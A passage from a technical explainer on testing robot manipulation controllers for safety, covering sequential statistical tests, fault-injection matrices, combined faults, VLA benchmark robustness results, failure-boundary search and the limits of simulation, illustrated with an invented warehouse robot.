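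Vincent and colleagues recommend that a team write down, before the first trial, how many trials it will run and how it will choose the starting conditions. A team that wants to check the results before all the trials are finished can use a statistical test designed for that purpose.

A simple approach is to divide the permitted 5% error among the checks. With four planned checks at 1.25% each, a run without failures must reach about 4,400 trials instead of 3,000 to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a version that checks after every trial from the second onwards. At trial t it allows an error of only α ÷ (t × (t + 1)), where α is the total permitted error. However long the test runs, these amounts add up to no more than half of α. But the individual checks become very strict. At trial 100, with α at 5%, the permitted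 error is about 0.0005%.

A running score is more efficient. In the warehouse, the score could start at 1 and change after each trial according to how much better the result fits a harmful-contact rate of 1 in 10,000 than a rate of 1 in 1,000. Each clean transfer multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each harmful contact divides it by ten. The approver accepts the controller if the score reaches 20.

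If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The testers can therefore check the score after every transfer and stop whenever they like. A clean run reaches 20 after about 3,300 trials, only about 11% more than a test with a fixed number of trials needs. A run with one harmful contact reaches 20 after about 5,900 trials, and a run with two after about 8,400.

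The same idea can produce a *confidence sequence*, a bound that remains valid at every point in the test. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs one as a counterpart to the Clopper-Pearson interval. The method keeps a score of the evidence against each possible rate and discards a rate once its score passes a fixed threshold. The remaining rates form the interval.

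### Comparing two controllers

Much recent work on efficient robot testing compares two policies to decide which is better. This helps developers choose between training methods, but it does not certify that either policy is safe enough.

Comparing two policies can take many trials too. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy. Testers can save trials by running both policies from the same starting positions. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs can reveal a difference of 20 percentage points, assuming that the policies get different results in 30% of pairs. By comparison, measuring one policy's success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials.

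Sequential tests further reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) rates a procedure called STEP as the best available for comparing policies on success or failure. Gao and colleagues describe a sequential test, apparently STEP, that compares two policies in 10 to 50 trials. It needs up to 32% fewer trials for the same protection against errors.

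Snyder and colleagues extend sequential testing to graded results, such as the share of a task the robot completed or the smoothness of its movement. Their method, N-SCORE, also uses a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by 1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor ξ, which the method sets from earlier pairs, controls how much each difference changes the score. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With a 5% error limit, the test therefore declares the new policy better only when the score reaches 20.

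The researchers tried N-SCORE on data from more than 4,500 trials on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation. In the best cases, it needed 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size and 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure. Abuelsamen cites one comparison from this work that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail results but only 18 with graded ones. Graded results help because they distinguish a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved.

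In the warehouse, a test like this might show within a few dozen pairs that a retrained controller passes farther from the dummy than the old one did, but both controllers could still hit people far too often. Vincent and colleagues therefore calculate a separate bound for each policy, which shows how good each one is as well as which is better.

Certifying a low rate of harm does not allow the same large reduction in trials. A controller with a harmful contact rate of 1 in 1,000 trials has a more than 5% chance of completing any run much shorter than 3,000 trials without a harmful contact. A test that approves controllers after such a short run without harmful contact therefore exceeds the 5% error limit, whatever statistical method it uses.

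Measuring the force of every contact does not remove this limit either. Vincent and colleagues also give bounds for a distribution of measurements, which could cover the forces on the dummy. With 3,000 trials, the common version of that bound allows the true share of transfers above the force limit to be up to about 2.2 percentage points higher than the observed share. If no harmful contacts occur, counting them gives a bound 22 times tighter. The force readings are still worth keeping because testers could see from a run of hard but permitted contacts that something is wrong.

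### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will meet at work, that the robot stays the same, and that the results are scored correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, that can matter more than the choice of formula.

Trials are not independent if they mostly repeat the same situation. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. Repeating an easy arrangement a hundred times would have revealed little about the hard one.

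The 3,000 warehouse trials could have the same weakness. If the testers ran 30 arrangements of shelf, tote and dummy 100 times each, and the arrangement almost completely decided the outcome, the test would be closer to 30 independent trials. The upper bound would then be nearly 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Abuelsamen similarly points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the testers tried, not just on the total number of trials. The warehouse testers would learn more from 3,000 different arrangements.

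The trial conditions also have to match the work. In the ice-pouring test, the red object cut the success rate from 76% to 8%, and trials without it would have missed that drop. In the warehouse, a dummy that always stands upright provides no evidence about people who crouch. If crouching makes up 5% of exposed transfers and the trials include it in that proportion, only 150 trials involve crouching. Even if all of them are clean, the bound for a crouching person is 2%. An approver should look at the bound for each condition separately before combining them according to how often each condition occurs.

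Trial results can stop applying to a controller even if its weights stay the same. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded 13 successes in 20 trials of a shirt-folding policy. After the laboratory was reorganised, they tested it again from the same starting arrangements and got no successes in 8 trials. At the earlier success rate, eight straight failures would occur by chance about once in 4,400 sets of eight trials, so something in the surroundings had probably changed. Retraining is a more obvious reason that earlier results may no longer apply. In Jiang and Yang's experiment, another million training steps reduced a controller's success rate from 94.1% to 87.2%, so pooling trials from both versions would have given a rate that was inaccurate for each.

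Scoring mistakes are easy to overlook. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three people watching a robot pour out ice, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. A written definition of success would have settled it. Automated scoring can also go wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the software recorded a success in 5 of 200 simulated scenes before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

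Gao and colleagues report that the accuracy of one model that judges success from video, averaged over successes and failures, fell from 99% on its training videos to 62% on new ones filmed from a person's viewpoint. They also note that a camera-based model can't detect excessive force. The warehouse testers therefore need force sensors in the places the robot might hit, because a dummy with sensors only in its chest would record nothing if the gripper crushed its hand.

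If the sensors detect only half of the harmful contacts, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a rate below 1 in 500, not below 1 in 1,000. The testers can check the sensors before the trials by striking the dummy with a known force at many points. If the sensors register 59 such blows without a miss, the zero-failure formula supports a detection rate of at least 95% for blows of that kind.

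## Trials with faults and near the operating limits

Trials under nominal conditions give little evidence about what a robot does when its camera freezes or its gripper starts to slip. These events are rare, so they barely affect average results, but they can cause most of the harm.

Suppose the controller in the warehouse makes a harmful contact in 1 of every 100,000 exposed transfers when everything works, and in 1 of every 10 when the camera image is frozen. The image is frozen in 1 of every 1,000 exposed transfers.

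| Camera | Exposed transfers a year | Chance of harmful contact | Harmful contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 39,960 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 |
| Frozen | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |

The camera freezes in 0.1% of the exposed transfers, but those transfers produce about 90% of the harmful contacts. Testers who ran 3,000 randomly chosen transfers would see about three frozen images and have a 72% chance of finishing without a harmful contact. If they instead froze the image on purpose in 30 trials, they would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one harmful contact.

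Testers therefore have to create the rare conditions themselves. They create degraded conditions by deliberately causing faults (fault injection). They create near-boundary conditions by changing the load, lighting or layout to approach the edge of the ODD or the point where the controller starts to fail.

### A fault matrix

A fault matrix lists the faults to inject, how severe each one should be, and when it should start. Testers choose the faults by going through the hazard analysis and asking, for each way the robot could hurt someone, which faults could cause it or make it worse. For example, a frozen image or a late command might make the arm swing toward a person, and a slipping grip or a worn joint might make a tote fall.

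This is a possible matrix for the invented robots.

| Fault | How testers produce it | Severity | An onset worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Cover the lens | A quarter, half or all of the image | As the arm reaches past the dummy |
| Frozen camera | Keep sending the last image | 0.2, 1 or 5 seconds | Just before the dummy moves |
| Miscalibrated camera | Turn the mount | 2, 5 or 10 degrees | Before the shift starts |
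| Delayed commands | Hold commands in a queue | 50, 200 or 400 milliseconds | As the base turns into an aisle |
| Lost network | Switch off the access point | 1 second, 10 seconds or for good | Halfway through a transfer |
| Worn joint | Fit a worn gearbox | Light, moderate or heavy wear | With the arm fully extended |
| Slipping grip | Reduce the gripping force | 10%, 30% or 50% less | As the tote leaves the shelf |
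| Low battery | Fit a nearly empty battery | 20%, 10% or 5% charge | At the start of a heavy lift |

With three onsets for each severity, the matrix has 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 cells. Completing 59 trials in a cell without a failure would support a failure rate below 5% for that cell. Running 59 in every cell would take 4,248 trials, or 85 hours at 50 an hour, plus the time needed to change the gearbox. The testers could run fewer trials on faults where a good independent barrier protects people and more on those where only the policy does.

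Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Blackout vs. Freeze* how much the timing of a fault can matter. They ran two VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on simulated tabletop tasks and disabled one camera at a time. π0.5 completed 21.3% of the tasks when the wrist camera went black at the start, and 77.3% when it went black after the gripper had closed. The later fault is not necessarily safer, since a robot that is already holding something can drop it.

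The type of fault matters as well. These are the results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start.

| Result | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Pressed with over 100 newtons for at least five control steps | 0% | 36.0% |

Black and frozen images both ruin the task, but a frozen image is far more dangerous. Suh and colleagues found that the policy's commands stay almost normal for the first 20 steps after the image freezes, then drift as the old image becomes more misleading. A monitor that checks only for black images would miss the freeze. The warehouse robot should at least check that each image is new.

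The same researchers then tried to make the models more tolerant, for example by including black images in training. Task success improved in some conditions, but unintended contact or disturbance of other objects sometimes increased. After such a fix, testers should repeat the contact measurements as well as count completed tasks.

On a physical WidowX arm, π0.5 completed 10 of 10 trials with working cameras, 9 when the scene camera's image was black and 5 when it was frozen. It completed none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition is very few, and the real arm did not consistently reproduce the simulated movements towards the joint limits, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to other robots.

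Testers also have to check that the fault they requested actually occurred. *Alpha* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated sensor lag in which the requested delays ranged up to 1.5 seconds, but the software stored only half a second of history, so the actual delay never exceeded that. The robot succeeded in all 15 trials. The delayed position was wrong by 2.5 centimetres, which made no difference because the gripper opened 8 centimetres wide. Reporting this as "passed with a 1.5-second delay" would misstate the delay and credit the controller with a tolerance that came from the gripper.

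### What counts as a pass

A robot can respond acceptably to a fault by continuing safely, switching to a safer mode, or reaching a safe state before anyone gets hurt, even if it doesn't complete the task. The approver should decide in advance which response each cell of the matrix requires. The hypothetical robot could carry on with a smudge on one of its two cameras. If it lost the network, it could finish the current transfer at low speed and then park. If the image froze while a person was within reach, it should stop.

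A safe state is only useful if the robot reaches it in time. Suppose the arm is 30 centimetres from the dummy and moving towards it at 0.5 metres a second when the image freezes. The arm needs 5 centimetres to brake, so it has to start braking within 0.5 seconds. A monitor that waits for ten identical images at 20 images a second would use up all of that time. Testers should therefore record when the robot detected the fault, when it came to rest, and whether it hit anything.

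*CAPABLE* (2026), which proposes a way for VLA models to keep working with damaged joints, describes halting as the usual response to a detected fault. Halting is a sensible default for an arm with good brakes, but a poor one for a balancing humanoid or a warehouse robot holding a tote over someone's head.

A robot can also pass by luck. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. It records whether the robot attempts the action (comes within 10 centimetres of a relevant object), commits to it (reaches a point where harm is almost unavoidable) and completes it. A robot that drops the power bank just above the stove has not completed the hazardous task, but it came close to doing so.

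The researchers trained four VLA models further on safe tasks only. The models became better at these tasks but also carried out more of the hazardous ones. A clumsy controller can therefore look safer than its more capable successor. In the warehouse, testers should record the arm's closest distance to the dummy in every fault trial, because a miss by two centimetres is a warning.

The trial should continue after the fault ends, because recovery has its own hazards. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports an experiment that locked a simulated robot's joint for a while and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards. By then the arm was far from the positions the policy normally encountered, and releasing the joint was not enough to bring it back.

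Suppose the warehouse network fails for ten seconds, and somebody walks into the space in front of the robot. When the connection returns, the robot must discard the old commands and look again before it moves. Testers can check this by moving a dummy into that space during the interruption.

### Faults that combine

Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the arm normally passes the dummy with 10 centimetres to spare, and a delay and a turned camera each shift its path by 6 centimetres. Either fault alone leaves a gap of at least 4 centimetres, but if both shift the arm towards the dummy, the arm hits it.

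Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested the learned controller π0.5 in 4,000 simulated trials, 200 for each of 20 combinations of camera angle and delay. They counted a safety violation when the robot moved an object that was not part of the task by more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons of force.

| Share of trials with a violation | No delay | 400-millisecond delay |
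|---|---|---|
| Usual camera angle | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Camera turned by 60 degrees | 21.5% | 58.5% |

They calculate the interaction between the two changes as

I = R(both) − R(camera only) − R(delay only) + R(neither)

where R is the rate of violations. Here I is 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 percentage points. If the two effects had simply added up, I would be zero and the combined rate would be 25%. An engineer who tested the delay with a well-placed camera would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

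A 60-degree turn is much larger than most accidental knocks. The interaction was statistically clear in 6 of the 12 combinations, mostly those with larger changes, so two small faults may well be no worse together than separately. But a 200-millisecond delay already added 16.5 points at 60 degrees, and π0.5 takes about that long to compute its commands on an ordinary graphics card.

The effect of a delay also depends on how the software handles a late command. In *Homeward* (2026), task success fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when policies acted on images 0.25 seconds old. In Liu and Thapa Magar's trials with the usual camera angle, even a delay of 0.4 seconds reduced success by only 5 points. Their software skipped commands whose time had passed, whereas the robots in *Homeward* repeated movements they had already made. *Homeward* also used altered camera views, which probably explains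 some of the difference.

Waiting did much less harm. When robots fitted with *Homeward*'s correction for camera shifts held still while the computer worked, their success rates changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. A robot that can safely pause should probably do so instead of acting on an old image.

Testers can't assume that one policy will tolerate as much delay as another. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds. When the experimenters raised the computing time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and performed much worse. Testers should measure the delay on the computer and software that will run in the warehouse.

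The eight faults in the matrix make 28 pairs, and with three severities for each fault there are 252 combinations. Testing them all would be impractical, so the testers should start with pairs that could have a common cause. For example, a low battery may force the computer to run more slowly, which delays the commands, and a collision may turn the camera and damage a joint. After that, they can choose pairs that reduce the same safety margin, like the two path errors at the start of this example.

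### Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions

Researchers have tested changes in the scene far more than hardware faults. Much of their work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLA models score above 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes those tasks in seven ways and reports the success rate for each. The table compares its results for OpenVLA-OFT with those for two newer models, ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the model introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026).

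| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Layout of objects | 74.2% | Not given here | 58.4% |
| All changes, including image noise | 69.6% | 80.0% | 87.8% |

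ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the original LIBERO tasks, so its success rate fell by nearly 17 points overall with the changes and by about 31 when the camera moved. All three models performed much better with different backgrounds and lighting than with a different viewpoint. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models, which averaged 58.3% under camera changes and 95.4% under lighting changes. The paper suggests that a new viewpoint changes how positions in the image relate to positions in the world, while different lighting mostly changes appearance.

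ΔWAM had the highest overall score in its own paper's comparison, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, but its success under camera changes was 14.9 points below the best competitor's. If a warehouse's camera mounts tend to work loose, the owner might do better with a model that scores lower overall but handles camera changes better.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the original tasks mostly reflect memorised responses. According to a later summary in *ROBOGATE*, a paper on testing robot policies, such scores fell to nearly zero in LIBERO-PRO when testers changed object positions, instructions or other parts of the task, a much larger drop than in LIBERO-Plus. The size of the drop depends on how far the testers move the objects, so an approver should ask how much the testers changed as well as what the success rate was.

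Averages can also hide changes in individual trials. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran a GR00T policy on 80 matched pairs of simulated household tasks, with one normal run and one altered run in each pair. With the smallest change in camera angle, the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 trials, the same as in the normal runs, but eight trials had switched outcome, four in each direction. With the middle change, 21 successes became failures and 6 failures became successes. Some of these switches may be random, but the testers would want to watch the videos of those 21 trials.

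Real-robot results are scarcer. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 physical trials of two policies, with ten trials for each combination of task and condition. Both policies did well under normal conditions and much worse under most of the visual changes, which included missing, contradictory and outdated camera views. With so few trials per combination, the results are better evidence that the problem exists outside simulation than of its exact size.

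These benchmarks mix degraded and near-boundary conditions, and an approver has to separate them. The classification depends on the ODD.

| Change | Class in the invented warehouse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody knocks the camera out of position | Degraded | The mount is no longer as specified |
| The image sensor becomes noisy | Degraded | The sensor has lost quality |
| The software sends an instruction for the wrong task | Degraded | The input is faulty |
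| The aisle is as dim as the ODD allows | Near-boundary | Everything works, but the light is at its limit |
| The tote stands at the far end of the arm's reach | Near-boundary | The controller has little room for error |
| A new poster hangs behind the shelf | Nominal | The ODD allows any background |
| A worker gives a spoken instruction | Outside the ODD | The robots take orders only from the warehouse software |

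The robot should still do its job safely near the boundary of the ODD, because the owner is allowed to use it there, but it may stop in degraded conditions. A camera test could belong in either class. If the ODD allowed installers to choose between several camera mounting positions, an unusual one would be a near-boundary condition and the robot would have to work with it.

The wording of instructions matters less in this warehouse than on a benchmark because the software always uses the same text, but an instruction could still be missing or wrong. *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes tests in which the robot receives an instruction for another task, random words or no instruction. In the warehouse, the robot should do nothing in such a test.

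### Searching for the boundary

A fault matrix covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. To find where a controller starts to fail, testers need to search across combinations of conditions. Suppose eight conditions can vary, such as the weight of the tote, the friction of its surface and the brightness of the aisle. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take 100 million trials.

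*Space-filling sampling* spreads a smaller number of trials across all these conditions. In one common form, Latin hypercube sampling, a program divides each range into as many equal slices as there are trials and uses every slice exactly once. With 100 trials and tote weights from 0 to 20 kilograms, one trial would use a weight between 0 and 0.2 kilograms, another between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. The program does the same for friction and light, then combines the values at random.

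Many trials will be uninformative. If the robot always lifts a 2-kilogram tote and never lifts a 40-kilogram one, testers learn almost nothing from more trials at either weight. They can learn more by concentrating later trials near the point where the robot starts to fail.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure, rather than a single set of conditions. A search program trained by trial and error might control when the dummy steps forward and which image arrives late. This method suits accidents that need several ordinary events in a row, which separate fault trials would miss.

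In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a program to make small changes to the shapes of objects and finds severe failures that standard tests miss. For the warehouse, a red team might bend the rim of a tote, wrap a shelf post in reflective tape, or send in someone in a tote-coloured jacket.

### ROBOGATE

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) combines a boundary search with a pass-or-fail gate. Kim works for AgentAI, the Seoul company behind the open-source tool, and the paper recommends the tool. The search varied eight conditions: friction, weight, size, shape, placement, the number of obstacles, how far off-centre the object's centre of mass was, and the error in the robot's joint positions.

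The first stage ran 20,000 simulated pick-and-place trials. Half used a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, which succeeded in 33.3% of its trials. The other half varied only five conditions and used a UR5e arm with a suction gripper, which succeeded in 74.3%.

For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous condition into ten slices and kept those in which the Franka had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim then ran another 10,000 Franka trials with conditions sampled from the narrowed ranges. Of these trials, 30% used slippery objects weighing at least half a kilogram, where success fell most steeply. The Franka succeeded in 63.9% of the trials in this stage.

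From the combined Franka trials, Kim fitted a formula for the chance of success, P, given friction μ and mass m in kilograms:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

The left side is zero when P is 50%, and Kim calls the line where this happens the failure boundary. Solving for μ gives

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction of at least 0.43 for an even chance of success. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82, but the paper's text gives 0.62, so it would be safer to recalculate the boundary from the data before using it.

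The evidence that focused sampling helps is also weak. Kim scores the risk model by AUC, the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. AUC rose from 0.754 with the first stage to 0.780 with both, but the second stage also doubled the amount of Franka data. Kim lists a comparison with 20,000 evenly spread trials, but gives it the same 0.754 as the first stage alone. Only 31.1% of the second-stage trials landed in the 30–70% band, compared with the roughly 40% that Kim would expect from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

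A more basic limitation is that a scripted controller made all these movements, so the boundary applies to a hand-written program in a simulator. Kim had not yet checked it on a real robot. A learned controller could fail in quite different places, for instance when the lighting changes, which wouldn't affect a scripted controller that ignores the camera.

The gate itself has five thresholds, and a policy must meet all of them.

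| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per task | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline |

ROBOGATE requires zero collisions, but the industrial test suite contains only 68 scenarios. Completing 68 independent trials without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 4.3%. ROBOGATE also combines several results into a "confidence score" out of 100. One policy scored 49 without completing any task, because it earned points for avoiding collisions and finishing quickly. The separate thresholds are much more useful to an approver than this score.

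### From 97.65% to 0 of 68

Kim reports that NVIDIA's learned policy GR00T N1.6, after further training on LIBERO tasks, completed 97.65% of them in MuJoCo, the simulator LIBERO uses. The same weights completed none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Six other vision-language-action (VLA) entries also completed none, while a scripted controller completed all 68.

Kim concludes that a policy with a high benchmark score may not be ready for industrial work. That conclusion is reasonable, but this experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the policy's weaknesses and how much from the way Kim connected it to the new simulator.

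Several mismatches are possible. The GR00T policy expects images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but the description of the Isaac Sim setup mentions only one screen-capture camera. If the wrist image was missing or wrong, near-total failure would be unsurprising, since GR00T completed only 8.0% of tasks in Suh and colleagues' tests when its wrist camera image was black from the start. The two simulators also render light and materials differently. The software multiplied every policy's movement commands by the same fixed factors, which may not match the scale each policy learned. Kim suspects such a mismatch in another model, SmolVLA, which collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios.

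The scripted controller's perfect score shows that the robot could physically complete the tasks. Kim argues that it also rules out a fault in the test system, but a scripted controller doesn't need to interpret camera images or have learned commands rescaled, so its success doesn't test those parts. The paper also says in one place that the camera and environment were unchanged between simulators, but in another it lists different cameras, objects and layouts.

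A few further tests could distinguish between the explanations. The experimenters could replay successful LIBERO movements in Isaac Sim to check the scaling. They could then rebuild one LIBERO scene there, with both cameras in their original positions, and change the rendering, objects and layout one at a time. If the policy worked at first but failed when the table changed colour, that would be strong evidence that the policy is weak.

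A policy that completes 0 of 68 tasks with the interface it will use in deployment should not pass a release gate, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the interface is at fault, an engineer may be able to fix it in an afternoon. Whether either simulator resembles the real robot is a separate question.

### Choosing trials on a real robot

A search that needs tens of thousands of trials is feasible only in simulation. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to map a policy's performance with about 100 physical trials. They tested the VLA model π0 on a UR5e arm in three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot before putting a block inside.

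The trials varied the position of a block on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table and the viewpoint of the camera. The first round covered all 2,331 possible arrangements once each, at about a minute per trial, or nearly 39 hours in total. Each trial was scored for progress, so a robot that touched the block but failed to lift it scored higher than one that went the wrong way.

The researchers then used these recorded results to simulate a tester with a budget of 100 trials. The tester starts with 30 random arrangements. A statistical model uses their results to predict the score of every other arrangement and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester then picks the arrangement expected to provide the most information, looks up its recorded result, updates the model and repeats.

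This active method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random testing reached in 100. That would save about half an hour if each trial took a minute, but it could save days if someone had to replace a gearbox for each trial. Random testing was still a strong baseline, and the saving varied with the task and the statistical model.

The map also shows that the policy's scores depended most on the object's position, somewhat less on the camera position and least on the table height. This ranking reflects the size of each change. The new camera position was about 75 centimetres from the ones used in training, but the new table height differed by only 2.5 centimetres.

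When Liao and colleagues changed more than one factor at once, the drop in task progress scores was roughly the sum of the drops from each factor alone. The violations in Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment did not add up this way, possibly because harm begins only after the safety margin is gone, whereas progress scores fall gradually. Liao and colleagues also did not test delays. Their results therefore don't justify skipping combined fault trials near people.

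The method is designed to predict scores accurately across all arrangements, which is a drawback for safety work because a small dangerous region contributes little to overall accuracy. A progress score also can't distinguish a robot that stopped harmlessly from one that struck the table. The warehouse testers could apply the method to the arm's closest distance to the dummy instead, and add trials where the hazard analysis suggests trouble.

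### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Testers find failures faster by running trials where failures are common, so the failure rate in those trials is a poor guide to how often the controller will fail in ordinary work. *CART* (2026) describes a method for red teaming language models in which each test helps choose the next, and likewise warns that its results do not estimate failure rates in deployment.

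ROBOGATE's scripted Franka controllers failed in 66.7% of the evenly spread trials, 36.1% of the focused trials and none of the 68 industrial scenarios. These rates differ largely because the testers chose different conditions for each set. None of them is the failure rate in a particular factory, because no factory handles slippery, heavy and awkward objects in exactly those proportions.

To estimate a field rate, the testers need to know how often each condition occurs:

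field failure rate = Σ (share of work in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a search in the invented warehouse produces the following results for dropped totes.

| Condition | Search trials | Drops | Share of real transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light and load | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Dim aisle | 400 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Dim aisle and heavy tote | 500 | 250 | 0.1% |

The robot dropped the tote in 270 of 1,000 search trials, or 27%. Weighting the drop rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs gives an estimate of 0.9% × 5% + 0.1% × 50%, or about 0.1%. This estimate is uncertain because normal conditions make up nearly all the work, and 100 trials there without a drop can't rule out a drop rate of up to 3%. Reducing that uncertainty takes a large number of ordinary trials, which a search can't replace.

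The calculation also assumes that the trials within each condition are chosen at random. If a program kept choosing the darkest spot in the dim aisle because the robot had already failed there, 5% would overstate the failure rate for dim aisles generally. The simplest solution is to keep two sets of trials, one that searches for weaknesses and one chosen at random to measure how often they cause failures.

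A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the controller may be good or the search may be bad. Testers can check the search by running it on a controller with a known weakness, such as one that always reaches too far when the shelf is empty. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find other problems is only weak evidence that there are none.

### From the failure boundary to a permitted limit

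The permitted limit should be well inside the point where the controller starts to fail. Kim's suggested limits for the Franka lack such a margin. They allow objects with a friction above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kilograms, but the fitted formula gives an object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kilograms only a 35% chance of success.

The friction limit comes from the point where success averages 50%, although ROBOGATE's own gate requires 92%. Each limit also covers only one condition, even though heavy objects need more friction than light ones. When two conditions interact, the approver should limit them together, for example by setting a lower maximum weight for slippery totes.

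To set a margin, the testers begin with the failure rate they can tolerate. Suppose the chance that the invented robot drops a tote follows an S-shaped curve:

P(drop) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (m − m₅₀)))

Here m is the mass of the tote, m₅₀ is the mass at which the robot drops half the totes, and k is how steeply the risk rises with mass. The testers estimate m₅₀ at 22 kilograms and k at 1.5 per kilogram.

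| Tolerated drop rate | Maximum mass on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 22.0 kg |
| 1 in 100 | 18.9 kg |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.9 kg |

They then subtract allowances for anything that could bring the real boundary closer. If the weight recorded for a tote can be wrong by 0.3 kilograms, and a worn gripper loses 0.5 kilograms of capacity before maintenance staff replace it, a target of 1 in 10,000 leaves 15.1 kilograms, just above the warehouse's limit of 15 kilograms. The weakest of the 20 robots should determine the allowance, since all of them will carry the same totes.

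The curve is least reliable at the low failure rates that matter most, because testers gather most of their data near the 50% point and have hardly observed those rates. If k is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the mass for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 falls from 15.9 to 14.3 kilograms, before any allowances. The limit of 15 kilograms would then be too high, even though the 50% point had not moved.

The testers should therefore run many trials at the proposed limit, with full 15-kilogram totes, a gripper near the end of its service life and the dimmest permitted lighting. If 300 such trials produce no drops, they support a drop rate below 1%. This is a much weaker claim than a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it does not depend on the shape of the curve. If several totes fall, the limit is too high, whatever the curve predicts.

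## When simulation counts as evidence

A simulated robot can drop thousands of totes without damaging anything or hurting anyone. But the GR00T policy that completed 97.65% of its tasks in one simulator completed none of 68 in another, so an approver has to know how a simulator relates to the real robot before relying on it. How close that relation must be depends on what the approver wants to conclude.

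### Finding failures, ranking versions and estimating rates

A simulator can be least accurate when it is used to find failures. If the simulated warehouse robot clips a dummy while turning with a wide tote, engineers can repeat the turn on the real robot behind a fence. If the real robot also clips the dummy, they have found a fault, even if the simulator is wrong about everything else. If it doesn't, they have lost only the hour they spent on the test.

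Ranking controller versions in simulation requires that the simulator's errors affect each version about equally. If the simulated floor is too slippery, both the old and the new controller will do worse than they would on the real floor, and the better one will probably still score higher. But the ranking can reverse if the new controller relies on shadows that the simulator renders badly and the old one ignores them.

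Estimating a real failure rate is much harder, because the simulator's error has to be small compared with the rate, or testers have to measure the error and correct for it. Waymo's predicted collision risk is such an estimate. The next example is a simulator that ranks perfectly but can't be used to estimate failure rates.

| Invented controller | Real drop rate | Simulated drop rate |
|---|---|---|
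| A | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 2% | 0.2% |
| C | 4% | 0.4% |

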